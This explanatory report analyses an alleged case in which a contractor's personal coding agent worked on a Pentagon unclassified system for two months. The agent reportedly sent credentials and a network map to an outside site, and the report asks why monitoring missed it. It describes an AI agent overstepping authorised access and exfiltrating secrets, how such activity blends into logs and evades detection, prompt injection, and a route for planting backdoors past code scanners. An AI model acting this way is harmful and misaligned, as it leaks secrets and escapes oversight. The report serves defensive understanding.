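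| Compromise | An attacker obtained them from the website or through planted instructions | A source raises a compromise of the third-party software as a possibility | Signs of a break-in at the website, or planted text in the agent's session record |
| Misuse | An attacker logged in with the credentials or used the map to plan an attack | No outlet reports any | Login records that the employee and the agent's work can't explain |

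The traffic to Anthropic would be a separate exposure if the Pentagon hadn't authorised the service for this information. That traffic would follow almost automatically from the alleged connection, so WIRED's "appears" doesn't apply to it. The exposure would be less alarming than an unknown website holding the Pentagon's passwords, because Anthropic is a known company with published rules on how long it keeps data.

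The risk from the website depends largely on whether it kept the data. Some services discard a request after processing it, while others keep everything they receive. Nobody has reported which this one does, and Antipov writes that it is unknown whether anyone could have used the information. If the website kept nothing, someone who broke in later would not find the data, but an attacker already inside could have copied it as it arrived.

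The lack of reported misuse is mildly reassuring at best, because an intruder using valid credentials can look like the employee. Changing the passwords and cancelling the keys would make the exposed ones useless. The map would be harder to neutralise, because it stays accurate until someone rearranges the servers. No outlet reports whether anyone has disabled the credentials or rearranged the servers.

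## Why two months could pass before anyone noticed

The agent reportedly ran for two months before someone identified it and patched the weakness. 凤凰网, like most outlets, counts the two months up to the discovery. InternetUA writes instead that the weakness stayed open for two months, which would include any delay between finding the agent and shutting it out. Such a delay is possible, since Accenture's staff reportedly didn't treat the matter as urgent at first. In that case, someone noticed the agent in less than two months, and the slow response took up the rest of the time.

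No outlet reports who found the agent, or whether monitoring software had raised an earlier alert that nobody followed up. Missed alerts are a familiar problem. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* describes an exercise in which staff from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked two organisations to test their defences. At one, in the government services sector, a security centre received low- and medium-severity alerts about the attack and didn't act on them. The organisation had several such centres, and its system owners worked separately, which made it harder to pass on warnings. The system in WIRED's story reportedly serves several intelligence agencies, so it might also have been unclear who should act on an alert there.

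### What the defenders' records would contain

Defenders of a network like NIPRNet can check records from the internet gateways, the login system, the user's machine, and the code and cloud services. An agent working under an employee's login would probably leave traces in all of them.

A gateway can record which machine connected to which outside address, when, and how much data went each way. Most websites encrypt their traffic, so the gateway can't read the contents unless its operator decrypts them. Claude Code would show up as a stream of connections to Anthropic throughout the working day, with a lot of data going out. The rest of the agent's traffic would look like a programmer's, with visits to documentation pages, downloads of software packages, and calls to cloud services. One more website wouldn't stand out unless someone had already marked it as forbidden. The malware filter described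 in DISA's older account of the gateways is better at stopping harmful files from coming in than passwords from going out.

The traffic to Anthropic is the hardest part of the two months to explain. It goes to a recognisable address, and from February 2026 the Pentagon had a specific reason to look for it. Perhaps the gateways allowed it and nobody reviewed the records. Or the program may have run on a machine that reached the internet through another network, such as Accenture's, so the Pentagon's gateways would have had no record of it. The coverage places the agent on NIPRNet but doesn't identify the machine.

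Login records are less revealing, because an agent using the employee's credentials appears under the employee's name. Its pattern of activity might look odd, such as working late at night or making hundreds of requests in a few minutes, but programmers also run scripts that do this. Monitoring software therefore compares an account with its own past behaviour, which works poorly if the employee was new to the system or had used the agent almost from the start.

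Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm, finds that some attackers stay hidden for more than a year, often by using legitimate credentials and built-in tools so that their activity looks like ordinary administration. The Accenture employee's agent was reportedly doing ordinary administration with an administrator's login, so it would have blended in without anyone trying to hide it.

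The agent should have been most visible on the user's machine. Many organisations install endpoint detection software, which records the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make. Such software would have recorded Claude Code by name, along with the commands it launched. A long run of commands a second or two apart isn't suspicious by itself, since one instruction to build and test a large project can start hundreds of processes. The program's name is a better clue, but only to someone who knows the program isn't allowed there. The records go to whoever manages the machine, so if that was Accenture, the Pentagon may never have received them.

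Code and cloud logs would record the agent's saved changes, and any servers it started, under the employee's account. A colleague might notice a sudden rise in output, but in 2026 that could just as well mean that a programmer had started using an approved AI tool or had a deadline. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), has been in force since 8 September. It requires the department's components to authorise and monitor the automated pipelines that test and deliver code, and to treat them as critical infrastructure. If the agent started before early July, its two months ended before the instruction took effect.

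Each of these records could look innocent alone. The activity would look much more suspicious to someone who held all the records and compared them, because a machine was exchanging text with Anthropic all day while an administrator's account read files and saved code at the same moments. But the records may have been divided among the Pentagon, Accenture and a cloud company.

Old records also disappear. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a Mandiant vice-president describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs and warns that it is too short for the longest intrusions. A two-month run fits within 90 days with about a month to spare. An investigator who secured the logs on the day of the discovery could have reconstructed the whole run, but one who began six weeks later would have lost roughly the first two weeks.

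### The controls meant to catch it

The simplest control is a gateway that allows connections only to a list of permitted outside services, which works even if nobody recognises suspicious behaviour. If Anthropic had not been on the list, an agent whose traffic went through that gateway could not have worked, and a list without the third-party website would have stopped the reported transfer too. But programmers need many websites, and administrators who keep the list short get constant requests for exceptions, so many organisations instead block known bad addresses and allow the rest.

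The reported NIST flag wouldn't necessarily have helped such a blocklist, because a gateway can't block a website over a software flaw unless someone links the flaw to the site's address.

Scanning for secrets means searching outgoing text or saved code for strings that look like passwords or keys. Many cloud keys have a fixed format that a scanner can recognise, but ordinary passwords and lists of servers do not. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* argues that older data-loss tools assume information leaves as whole files, by e-mail or upload, whereas people give it to AI tools in fragments that look harmless individually. Akamai sells security products and has an interest in calling older ones outdated, but its point applies well to a coding agent. A scanner at the gateway also needs decrypted traffic, so it may never have been able to examine these transfers.

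Software inventories, by contrast, look for programs that shouldn't be there. Mandiant recommends giving staff a central store of approved tools, so that anything else stands out. It also describes malware called QUIETVAULT, which checks infected machines for AI command-line tools and uses them to find and steal access tokens for code services. An unregistered agent can therefore help a later intruder, so it is worth looking for even when its user means no harm. The inventory has to come from the machines themselves, because government purchasing records don't show subscriptions that employees pay for privately.

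#### Zero trust

Traditional network security concentrates on the boundary and mostly trusts whatever is inside. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) explains that zero trust instead requires an organisation to verify everything that tries to access its systems, including users and devices already on the network. Software checks who is making each request, from what device and for which data, before allowing or refusing it. Administrators also divide the network into small zones, so that access to one server doesn't give access to others.

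These checks would not necessarily have caught the agent. If the employee was allowed to read a file and the request came from their usual machine, a check on identity and device would approve it, whether the employee or the agent wrote it. The system needs a record of agents as separate users. The Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Activities*, the official work plan, begins with an inventory of identities that covers software as well as people and marks those with special rights, but an agent that uses a person's login doesn't appear in it.

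Other organisations aren't much better prepared. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the breached organisations in the company's yearly study secure identities that belong to software. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the share at 46% for AI work.

Zero trust might still have reduced the damage. Narrow zones could have kept the agent from learning much about neighbouring systems, so it would have had a less complete map of the network to send. A device check could also have rejected the employee's credentials if the agent used them from an unfamiliar machine.

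### How far the Pentagon had got in 2026

The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, to reach what it calls the target level of zero trust. Slides by Resnick (2025), from the department's zero-trust office, give fiscal 2032 as the date for the advanced level on ordinary unclassified and secret systems. So the reported incident came before the department expected to be finished.

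The latest public figure for department-wide progress is from February 2025. U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025) reports that the department's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities by then. The share has presumably risen a good deal since. In April 2025, DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the department had produced the strategy and reference architecture that Congress required but had not finished the policies for weapon systems and some other areas.

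Identity management was still a weak point in late 2026. On 6 November, eight days after WIRED's report, DISA invited companies to build a prototype of a new system for managing identities and access across the department. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, quotes one purpose of the system as letting the department know "who is on the network at any given time". DISA listed several faults in the existing one:

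- The department's directories of users are fragmented.
- The service that lets people log in across organisational boundaries is very slow.
- Older authorisation methods can't reassess the details of an identity as circumstances change.
- Some workflows fail to keep apart roles that different people should hold.

The fault in the authorisation methods matters most here, because a system that can't reassess a user is unlikely to react when an administrator's account starts behaving unusually. But the notice was written to request something better, so it naturally focuses on the old system's faults. The system in WIRED's story may also have used a different login service. Nothing suggests that the allegation prompted the notice, as the Pentagon had given DISA the job in 2025, with a deadline of September 2027. Companies had until 30 November to respond, so the prototype could not have helped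 during the reported two months.

Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*, reports a speech of 20 November in which DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, called running a zero-trust network "non-trivial" and said that commands need trained staff as well as the technology to do it. Stanton also told Harper that the Pentagon needs no special defences against commercial AI models that go rogue, because the same defences keep an AI system out whether or not anyone intended harm. He was talking about an incident in which OpenAI's models reportedly breached a data pipeline at the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing. His argument is sound for an AI system that has to break in, but much less reassuring when an employee gives the system a working login.

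The Air Force also dealt with a breach that month, of its main cloud platform, Cloud One. *Hackers breach US Air Force's flagship computing platform* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the intrusion was discovered during upgrade work. *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026), an Associated Press story published by SecurityWeek, adds that it affected no mission-critical or classified systems. No outlet connects this breach with the Accenture allegation. But if upgrade work rather than an alarm exposed intruders on a flagship platform, an agent with a valid login could plausibly go unnoticed on a less prominent system. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026), experts conclude from the breach that zero trust is a moving target and that the work is never complete.

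### Two months compared with other cases

Security firms measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before someone detects the intrusion. Mandiant bases its figures on targeted attacks it investigated in 2025, over more than 500,000 hours of work. IBM's yearly study covers 602 breached organisations, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the study's average times.

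| Kind of case | Time before detection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The Accenture employee's agent | About 60 days, reportedly | WIRED's anonymous sources |
| All intrusions | 14 days (median) | Mandiant |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) | Mandiant |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) | Mandiant |
| Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor | 393 days (mean) | Mandiant |
| Data breaches in IBM's study | 183 days (mean), plus 64 to contain | SecureWorld |

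Two months is about four times Mandiant's overall median detection time but only a third of IBM's average. The figures differ partly because a few very long cases raise a mean much more than a median, and partly because the firms study different sets of incidents. Mandiant's median is also low because criminals who lock a company's files have to announce themselves to collect a ransom. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Organisations found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, and other outsiders told them in the remaining 34%.

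The closest comparison is the North Korean workers who get remote jobs under false identities. Their employers give them real accounts, and they often do real programming, so there may be no break-in to detect. Half of those cases lasted more than four months, so two months is not unusually long for an agent with a valid login.

Still, an unauthorised tool differs from an intruder. An intruder usually has to get in, find out where things are and gain further rights, and each step can trigger an alarm. The employee's agent reportedly had a login with administrative access from the start. But nobody alleges that the employee hid, as intruders do. Colleagues may have seen Claude Code on the employee's screen without thinking it was their business. A manager might have quickly put a stop to it by asking the team which AI tools they used.

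The employee knew about the agent from the first day, so "unnoticed" can only mean that the people responsible for the system's security didn't know, or didn't realise that what they knew was a problem.

### How common personal AI accounts are at work

Defenders looking for one personal AI account may find a great many of them. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers October 2024 to November 2025, found that 67% of users reached AI services from work devices through accounts that didn't belong to their employer. That is presumably a share of employees who use AI, since the report counts 45% of employees as regular users, up from 15% a year earlier. The share using outside accounts fell slightly over the year, but the number of people using them must have grown considerably because so many more people were using AI.

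Verizon also examined 858,440 events in which data-loss software detected someone sending data, most often source code, to an AI tool the employer didn't trust. Unauthorised AI use had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in that dataset, and its share had quadrupled in a year. A single programmer could account for hundreds of these events.

Akamai counted conversations instead of users. Its data comes from LayerX, a company it recently bought, whose platform observes how customers' employees use AI. Employees used personal identities for 47% of the conversations. Of the conversations under a work e-mail address, 14% ran on a personal subscription, so more than half of all conversations took place outside employer-managed plans.

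Both datasets come from organisations that had installed software to watch for this. Those organisations may be stricter than average, or may have installed the software because they already had a problem. Neither dataset covers defence networks, where the rules are tighter and the rates are probably lower, or reports coding agents separately. Still, the figures make it easier to believe that an employee connected a personal account.

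Training in security doesn't prevent it either. Akamai, citing news reports, describes a US government official who put internal documents from CISA into a public AI tool during routine work in early 2026. CISA advises the rest of the government on network security. The documents were unclassified but not meant for such a tool.

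## Whether it was a threat to national security

The anonymous source who called the incident "100 percent a national security threat" also gave a reason. In the fuller quotation that Bot Mutiny carries, the source told WIRED that if someone had compromised the third-party software, a stranger might now be able to log in to a secure environment "without anyone knowing". The certainty of "100 percent" therefore rests on an "if". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

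1. Working credentials left the network.
2. An outsider could obtain them.
3. They would let that outsider into the system unnoticed.
4. What the system holds, or what someone can reach from it, matters to national security.

The chance that an intruder got in can be estimated by multiplying the chances of each step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that working credentials left, a 20% chance that a hostile outsider then obtained them, and a 50% chance that the credentials opened the system. The chance of an intrusion is then 7%, though a reader with different views about the website could easily arrive at 1% or 20%. Security staff would rightly call even a 7% chance of an intruder a threat in a system that several intelligence agencies use. The source's phrase is therefore defensible as a description of an opening that an adversary could use, but much too strong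 as a description of harm.

### Whether working credentials left the network

WIRED reported only that the transfer appears to have happened. Whether the credentials would still work is a separate question, and the answer depends on their type. A session token would probably be useless to anyone who found it a month later, but a plain password or a key made for scripts could keep working until someone cancelled it.

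The agent appears to have sent what Constantin calls "the credentials, passwords and a network map", so the passwords may have included some besides the employee's own. That could make things worse, since a password that a program uses to reach a database usually works without a smart card, and administrators can be slow to change it because they don't know what else will stop working. But this inference rests on one word in a summary, and no outlet reports how many passwords there were or what they gave access to.

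### Whether an outsider could obtain them

If the website's operator received the credentials, an outsider with no right to them had them, at least briefly, without breaking in. How much that matters depends on who the unnamed operator is.

The source was worried that someone else could break into the service. The evidence for this is the prompt-injection flaw that NIST reportedly flagged, but it only partly supports the worry. Attackers could use such a flaw to steal from the service's users without necessarily being able to read what the service has stored. Nobody has reported a break-in at the service.

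The Pentagon sometimes calls something dangerous before it has evidence of misuse. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Microsoft's use of Chinese technicians to support sensitive defence cloud systems had exposed the department to "unacceptable risk". He ended the practice while an outside audit of the technicians' code was still under way. By that standard, an unknown company holding an administrator's login would also be an unacceptable risk. The comparison is only partly fair, because Hegseth knew who had the access and which country they came from.

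### Whether they would open the system unnoticed

The agent reportedly worked under the employee's login for two months before anyone identified it, so if a stranger could also have used that login, quite plausibly nobody would have noticed.

The better objection is that the passwords might not have worked. A password alone won't get anyone past a smart-card check. A stranger would also need to reach the login page, and many internal systems accept connections only from inside the network or from registered machines.

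But the same source says the agent got around the normal login controls. If so, whatever credential the agent held worked without the card being presented each time, and might have worked for anyone else with a copy. The second factor is therefore less reassuring than it would be after an ordinary password leak. If the system also checked the device, that check could still have stopped a stranger.

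Administrators can also cancel credentials in minutes, which is probably the strongest point against "irreparable harm". But cancelling a login doesn't undo what an intruder has already done with it. If the agent sent the employee's login in its first week, the login could have been usable for about seven weeks before the discovery, plus however long Accenture's staff took to act. An intruder who got in during that time could have created another account or key that would still work after administrators cancelled the employee's login.

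The network map is harder to cancel, and hackers have used similar stolen data before. Defense One (2025) describes a Department of Homeland Security memo on Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that spent March to December 2024 inside one state's Army National Guard network. The group collected administrator credentials and network diagrams, which could help it break into Guard units in other states, according to the memo. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks* reports from the same memo that the group took configuration files from several government and infrastructure bodies in early 2024. At least one of those files later helped attackers exploit a weakness in another agency's network.

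Those cases are reason to take a leaked map seriously. But Salt Typhoon sought out the diagrams and knew how to use them. Nobody has shown that a hostile party has the map from the Accenture case, or that the map covers more than a few servers.

### Whether unclassified information can matter that much

The obvious reply to the source is that NIPRNet is an unclassified network. This matters because the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify information only if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. Information is classified as Confidential if they expect "damage", Secret if they expect "serious damage", and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". NIPRNet should hold only information that nobody has classified at any of these levels.

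Unclassified information can still be harmful. The order also tells officials not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, so some information that would do damage stays unclassified by design. And officials usually judge documents one at a time, so they can miss the harm an intruder could do by reading them all together.

#### Aggregation

Jake Williams, the former NSA hacker, made this second point to WIRED, using an example that 凤凰网 summarises. The location of hazardous materials and the weak points of the facilities that store them may each be unclassified, but together they could reveal something that ought to be classified.

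For example, a fire service might need a list of forty depots and the substances in each, while a separate set of maintenance reports mentions a broken camera or a gap in a fence. The list doesn't show how to get into the depots, and most of the fences in the reports surround nothing interesting. But someone who matches the two by site name learns which dangerous substances are behind broken fences.

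Under the 2009 order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standard for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. Volume alone is not enough. Specialists have long disagreed about when a compilation deserves classification, so two competent officials could reach different conclusions about the depots.

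Aggregation should worry people most in a centralised system, because the items are already in one place. An administrator's login increases the risk because it can open more than an ordinary user's, which may be limited to part of the collection. Matching documents used to take an analyst weeks, which gave some protection, but an AI model can now do much of that work quickly.

Something similar has happened to the US Navy. Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018), which relays a Washington Post report, says Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes from the unclassified network of a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. The stolen material included submarine communications data and information on a secretive project called Sea Dragon. According to Packet Storm's *China Blamed For Data Theft From US Navy*, officials said the data would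 be considered unclassified on its own but could count as classified "once compiled".

The Navy case shows that an unclassified network can hold national secrets. It is weaker evidence about the Accenture case, because the hackers took the Navy's documents, whereas the agent appears to have sent out a login and a map. No outlet reports that documents from the Pentagon system reached the third-party website, and the system could hold anything from submarine data to personnel forms. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which suggests that it holds something more sensitive than forms but doesn't establish it.

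#### The code itself

People also write software on the system, and some of that software is itself controlled information. Paragraph 3.5.e of DoW Instruction 8430.01, the Department of War's software policy, covers source code, build scripts, test data and design documents that have a specific military or space application. It classes them as controlled technical information, a kind of CUI, and requires at least "moderate" protection, the middle of three levels, for their confidentiality and integrity. Another paragraph applies the label "at inception", so the material is controlled from the time it is created, even before anyone marks it.

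If the employee's project had a specific military use, the agent was handling controlled information whenever it opened the code, even if it never opened a document. Any code it wrote would also have been controlled immediately. Code for an ordinary web page or a standard cloud server might not qualify. The instruction may not have been in force yet during the reported two months, though it cites existing defence procurement rules for the label.

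Controlled information is much less sensitive than classified information. Leaking a build script, for example, could break the rules without being useful to any foreign government.

### From the unclassified network to the secret ones

Williams also described how a breach of NIPRNet could spread to the isolated classified networks, SIPRNet and JWICS. Programmers test some tools and code on NIPRNet before staff install them on the other two. An attacker who used leaked credentials to enter the test environment could add a back door (a hidden way past security) to the code and wait for someone with the proper clearance to transfer it to a classified network.

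According to the Department of War's instruction, one purpose of the Pentagon's shared catalogue of software platforms and components is to make software portable across classification levels. The instruction also tells officials to accept standard evidence from earlier security checks instead of repeating the checks. This saves a great deal of work, but if the original check missed a back door, the next office may miss it too.

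Government reviewers use static application security testing, which examines code without running it. These tools are good at finding known kinds of error, such as a program that passes users' text to a database unchecked. But a deliberate back door need not contain an error. It might be one extra rule that gives administrator rights to any account with a particular name, which a scanner can't easily distinguish from the legitimate rules around it. According to 凤凰网's summary, Williams argues that the tools may not recognise a planted back door as a vulnerability, and may also miss faults in the logic of generated code. AI also writes code much faster than people do, so reviewers have more to read.

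Besides scanning, the instruction calls for running the software under test, feeding it unexpected input, trying to break into it, and having people review the code. A human must approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Random input would almost never contain a trigger of sixteen random characters, so a careful human reader is probably the best of these defences against a planted rule. The instruction also requires a verifiable record of where software came from and how it was built. That record should expose tampering during the build, but a change saved through the employee's real account would look legitimate in it.

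A back door on an isolated network also can't simply send secrets back to the attacker. It could do serious harm by corrupting data, disabling something at a bad moment or helping an accomplice who already works there, but most of these take more planning than stealing files over the internet.

No outlet reports that any of this happened. 凤凰网 describes the route as an expert's warning that WIRED's reporting doesn't confirm, and Antipov finds no evidence that attackers entered the secret networks. It isn't public whether the employee's code was meant for those networks. Williams's warning is a convincing argument about how the Pentagon should treat its unclassified test environments, but several more facts would be needed to show that this incident endangered secret systems.

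### What a damage assessment would have to establish

Replacing the passwords is the easy part. eSecurity Planet's *Accenture Confirms Breach After Hacker Claims 35GB Data Theft*, about a separate breach that a hacker dated to July 2026, gives the usual advice: replace exposed credentials immediately, then examine activity in the code stores and cloud accounts to find out whether anyone used them. Here an assessor would need to answer at least these questions:

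- Which credentials left, what did each one open, and when did it stop working? The answers fix the period in which an outsider could have used them.
- Could someone outside the network have logged in with them, without the employee's card or machine? An assessor can test this by trying it on a copy of the system with its old settings.
- Did anyone create accounts, keys or servers in that period that neither the employee nor the agent's task can explain?
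- What did the website's operator receive and keep, who controls the company, and who else could read its records?
- How much of NIPRNet did the map cover, and which of the weaknesses it revealed are still there?
- Which documents and code could the login reach, and which did the agent open?
- Where did the code from those two months go? If any of it reached SIPRNet or JWICS, someone has to compare the installed copies with a version that people have reviewed line by line.

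Accenture could answer some of these questions from its own records. It would need to get the gateway logs and anything on the classified networks from the Pentagon, and the website's records from the operator. It also could not decide by itself whether the exposed material, taken together, should have been classified. Under the Obama administration's order, a contractor who produces information that seems to need classification must send it promptly to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

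## Which AI tools were allowed on Pentagon work

Connecting the agent could have broken Pentagon rules in two ways, even if nothing reached the outside website. The Pentagon probably hadn't authorised a personal Claude Code account to handle the information on the system, and it had been trying to remove Anthropic's products from its networks since late February 2026. Every AI company's tools need authorisation, but the ban on Anthropic's products covers even the versions of Claude that the Pentagon had already approved.

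### What the Pentagon's software policy requires

The most explicit rule is paragraph 3.6 of the Department of War's Instruction 8430.01. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026).

Paragraph 3.6 prohibits anyone from putting non-public department information into a generative AI service unless the service is hosted on the department's own information systems and the department has approved it for its personnel. The paragraph lists code, configuration scripts, infrastructure definitions (files that describe a set of servers), schematics and documentation, which together cover nearly everything a coding agent has to read to put a service online.

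A personal Claude Code account fails that test because the model runs outside the department's systems. It would also fail the stricter conditions for AI services that help write the department's own software. Suppliers of those services must guarantee by contract that they won't use government data or prompts to train outside models, and designated officials must be able to audit how people use the services. A personal account doesn't come with that guarantee or audit access by default.

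Under the instruction, developers and their teams also "remain fully accountable" for code they produce with AI. Reviewers must treat that code as "unverified input" and check it for security flaws, logical errors and licence problems before it joins the rest of the code, much as they would handwritten code. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. An employee who saved an agent's code under their own name without telling anyone would have left a gap in that record, though the code should still have gone through ordinary review.

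The instruction binds the department's components, so it presumably applies to a contractor's employee only through the contract or the conditions for using the system. It exempts software in early research and prototyping. It also does not change the Director of National Intelligence's rules for intelligence agencies' systems. Because several intelligence agencies reportedly use the system in WIRED's story, those rules may govern part of it.

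### The rules that already applied

In most of the possible timelines, the agent's two months ended before 8 September. But paragraph 3.6 mostly spells out for AI what older rules already required:

- Instruction 8582.01, from December 2019, deals with the security of outside systems that process the department's non-public unclassified information. Anthropic's commercial servers would be such a system if an employee sent them that information.
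- Instruction 5200.48, from March 2020, sets the department's rules for CUI.
- Instruction 8510.01 sets out the Risk Management Framework, the process through which officials authorise systems and tools.
- The AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, from July 2025, sets security requirements for AI services.

A contractor also has its own duty to protect defence information wherever its contract includes DFARS clause 252.204-7012.

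When an official authorises a system, they accept the risk of running everything inside a defined boundary with a given kind of data. A team that wants to add something has to fit it within that boundary or get the authorisation updated. The Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for the department's software teams, applies this to AI tools and tells teams without authorised ones to start by getting them authorised. No outlet reports that anyone authorised the employee's account, and it seems very unlikely that an official would authorise a personal subscription.

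The employee could have made an understandable mistake, because the government had authorised Claude. The Pentagon rates cloud services by impact level, which indicates how sensitive their data may be. Level 2 is the lowest, and level 5 is the highest for unclassified information. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration authorised Claude for levels 4 and 5, which include controlled unclassified information (CUI), according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). So in January 2026 a programmer could truthfully have said that Claude was approved for CUI.

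An authorisation covers a particular service in a particular environment. The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In unrebutted court evidence, Anthropic said it can't see the department's prompts or change a model once the department is using it. Neither limit applies to a personal account, where Anthropic runs the model itself.

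### How much an agent may do by itself

The guide comes from the AI4SDLC Working Group, which advises on AI across the software development lifecycle, from planning a program to running it. The guide cites Instruction 8430 as a draft, so it dates from before the end of August 2026. It defines six levels of autonomy, and a team should choose the level separately for each task. The last column applies the levels to the invented web page that shows whether last night's backups succeeded.

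| Level | What the agent may do | With the backup page |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Suggest | Give advice only | Explains how to set up a server |
| 1, Draft artifacts | Draft code or plans that a person applies by hand | Writes the page for the programmer to copy into the project |
| 2, Propose changes | Produce a set of edits and a test plan for a person to approve | Lists the exact edits to the project |
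| 3, Bounded execution | Run commands in a closed-off environment, with limits and a way to undo the work agreed beforehand | Builds and tests the page on a practice server |
| 4, Create a merge request | Submit changes that only a person can merge | Submits the finished page for review |
| 5, Autonomous merge or deploy | Put changes into operation itself | Starts the live server and publishes the page |

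The working group recommends levels 1 and 2 for most teams. It advises teams working above impact level 2 to stay at levels 0 and 1 until they have tested their safeguards on their own kind of data. A system that holds CUI is above impact level 2, so this advice would apply to the system in WIRED's story. Level 5 needs formal governance and executive approval, and the group doesn't recommend it for most environments.

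If the Accenture employee's agent put code into operation and started servers without asking, it was working at level 5. Summaries of WIRED's report disagree about whether it started any servers. If the employee approved each command, level 3 is the nearest match, although an administrator's login on a live system is not a closed-off environment. Even if the agent only saved code into the system by itself, it was well past level 1.

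Every level assumes an authorised tool, so a low level would not have made the account acceptable. The guide also tells teams not to expose CUI or sensitive details such as IP addresses, server names and keys to AI systems. An employee could break that rule even at level 0 by pasting a settings file into a chat. The agent appears to have sent out credentials and a network map, which closely match what the guide tells teams to withhold.

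The guide is advice, so ignoring the levels would not by itself be an offence. For mixed teams of government and contractor staff, it places accountability with contracting officers, program managers and government technical leads, "not the individual contractor developer", whereas the instruction holds developers fully accountable for their code. The two are compatible if the developer answers for the code's quality and the government side for approving it. But this division works badly when the government side doesn't know there is an agent, since it then has nothing to approve.

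### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of the model. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to drop those as well. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

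Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two different laws, so two courts have ruled on it, with opposite results.

One law is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under this law in San Francisco. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin first ruled for the company on 26 March. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided nearly all the claims in Anthropic's favour without a trial. The court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and hadn't given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns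 an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system.

The other law is section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the 8 April order in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under this law while it considered the case. The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility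 to balance the risks of new technology.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later 17 former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. They argued that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. They also pointed out that Congress gave this court exclusive jurisdiction over such designations, so the San Francisco ruling can't undo its decision. The request was still undecided on 20 November, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.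 The designation under the 2018 act stands until the full court acts.

### Whom the designation binds

Headlines about a "ban on Anthropic" run together several measures of different scope.

| Measure | Whom it restricts | Whether it would reach this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Every company that does business with the military, in all its dealings with Anthropic | Yes as worded, but the San Francisco court found that he had no legal authority for it |
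| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor on purchases for national security systems | Doubtful, because a personal subscription isn't a Pentagon purchase. The San Francisco court also ruled the designation unlawful |
| Designation under section 4713 | Anthropic, as a supplier in the department's covered purchases | Only indirectly, for the same reason. The D.C. Circuit upheld it |
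| Chief information officer's memo of 5 March | The department's components, and defence contractors through their contracts | Most directly, because it concerns what runs on the networks |

The memo required components to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. The memo matters more here than the designations, which mainly concern what the department and its suppliers buy. An employee who signs in with their own subscription may not be buying anything for the Pentagon, but they are putting an Anthropic product on its network. It isn't public whether Accenture's contract contained the prohibition at the time. It is unclear how much of the memo remains in effect after the San Francisco ruling, although the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves the department free to keep Claude off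 its systems.

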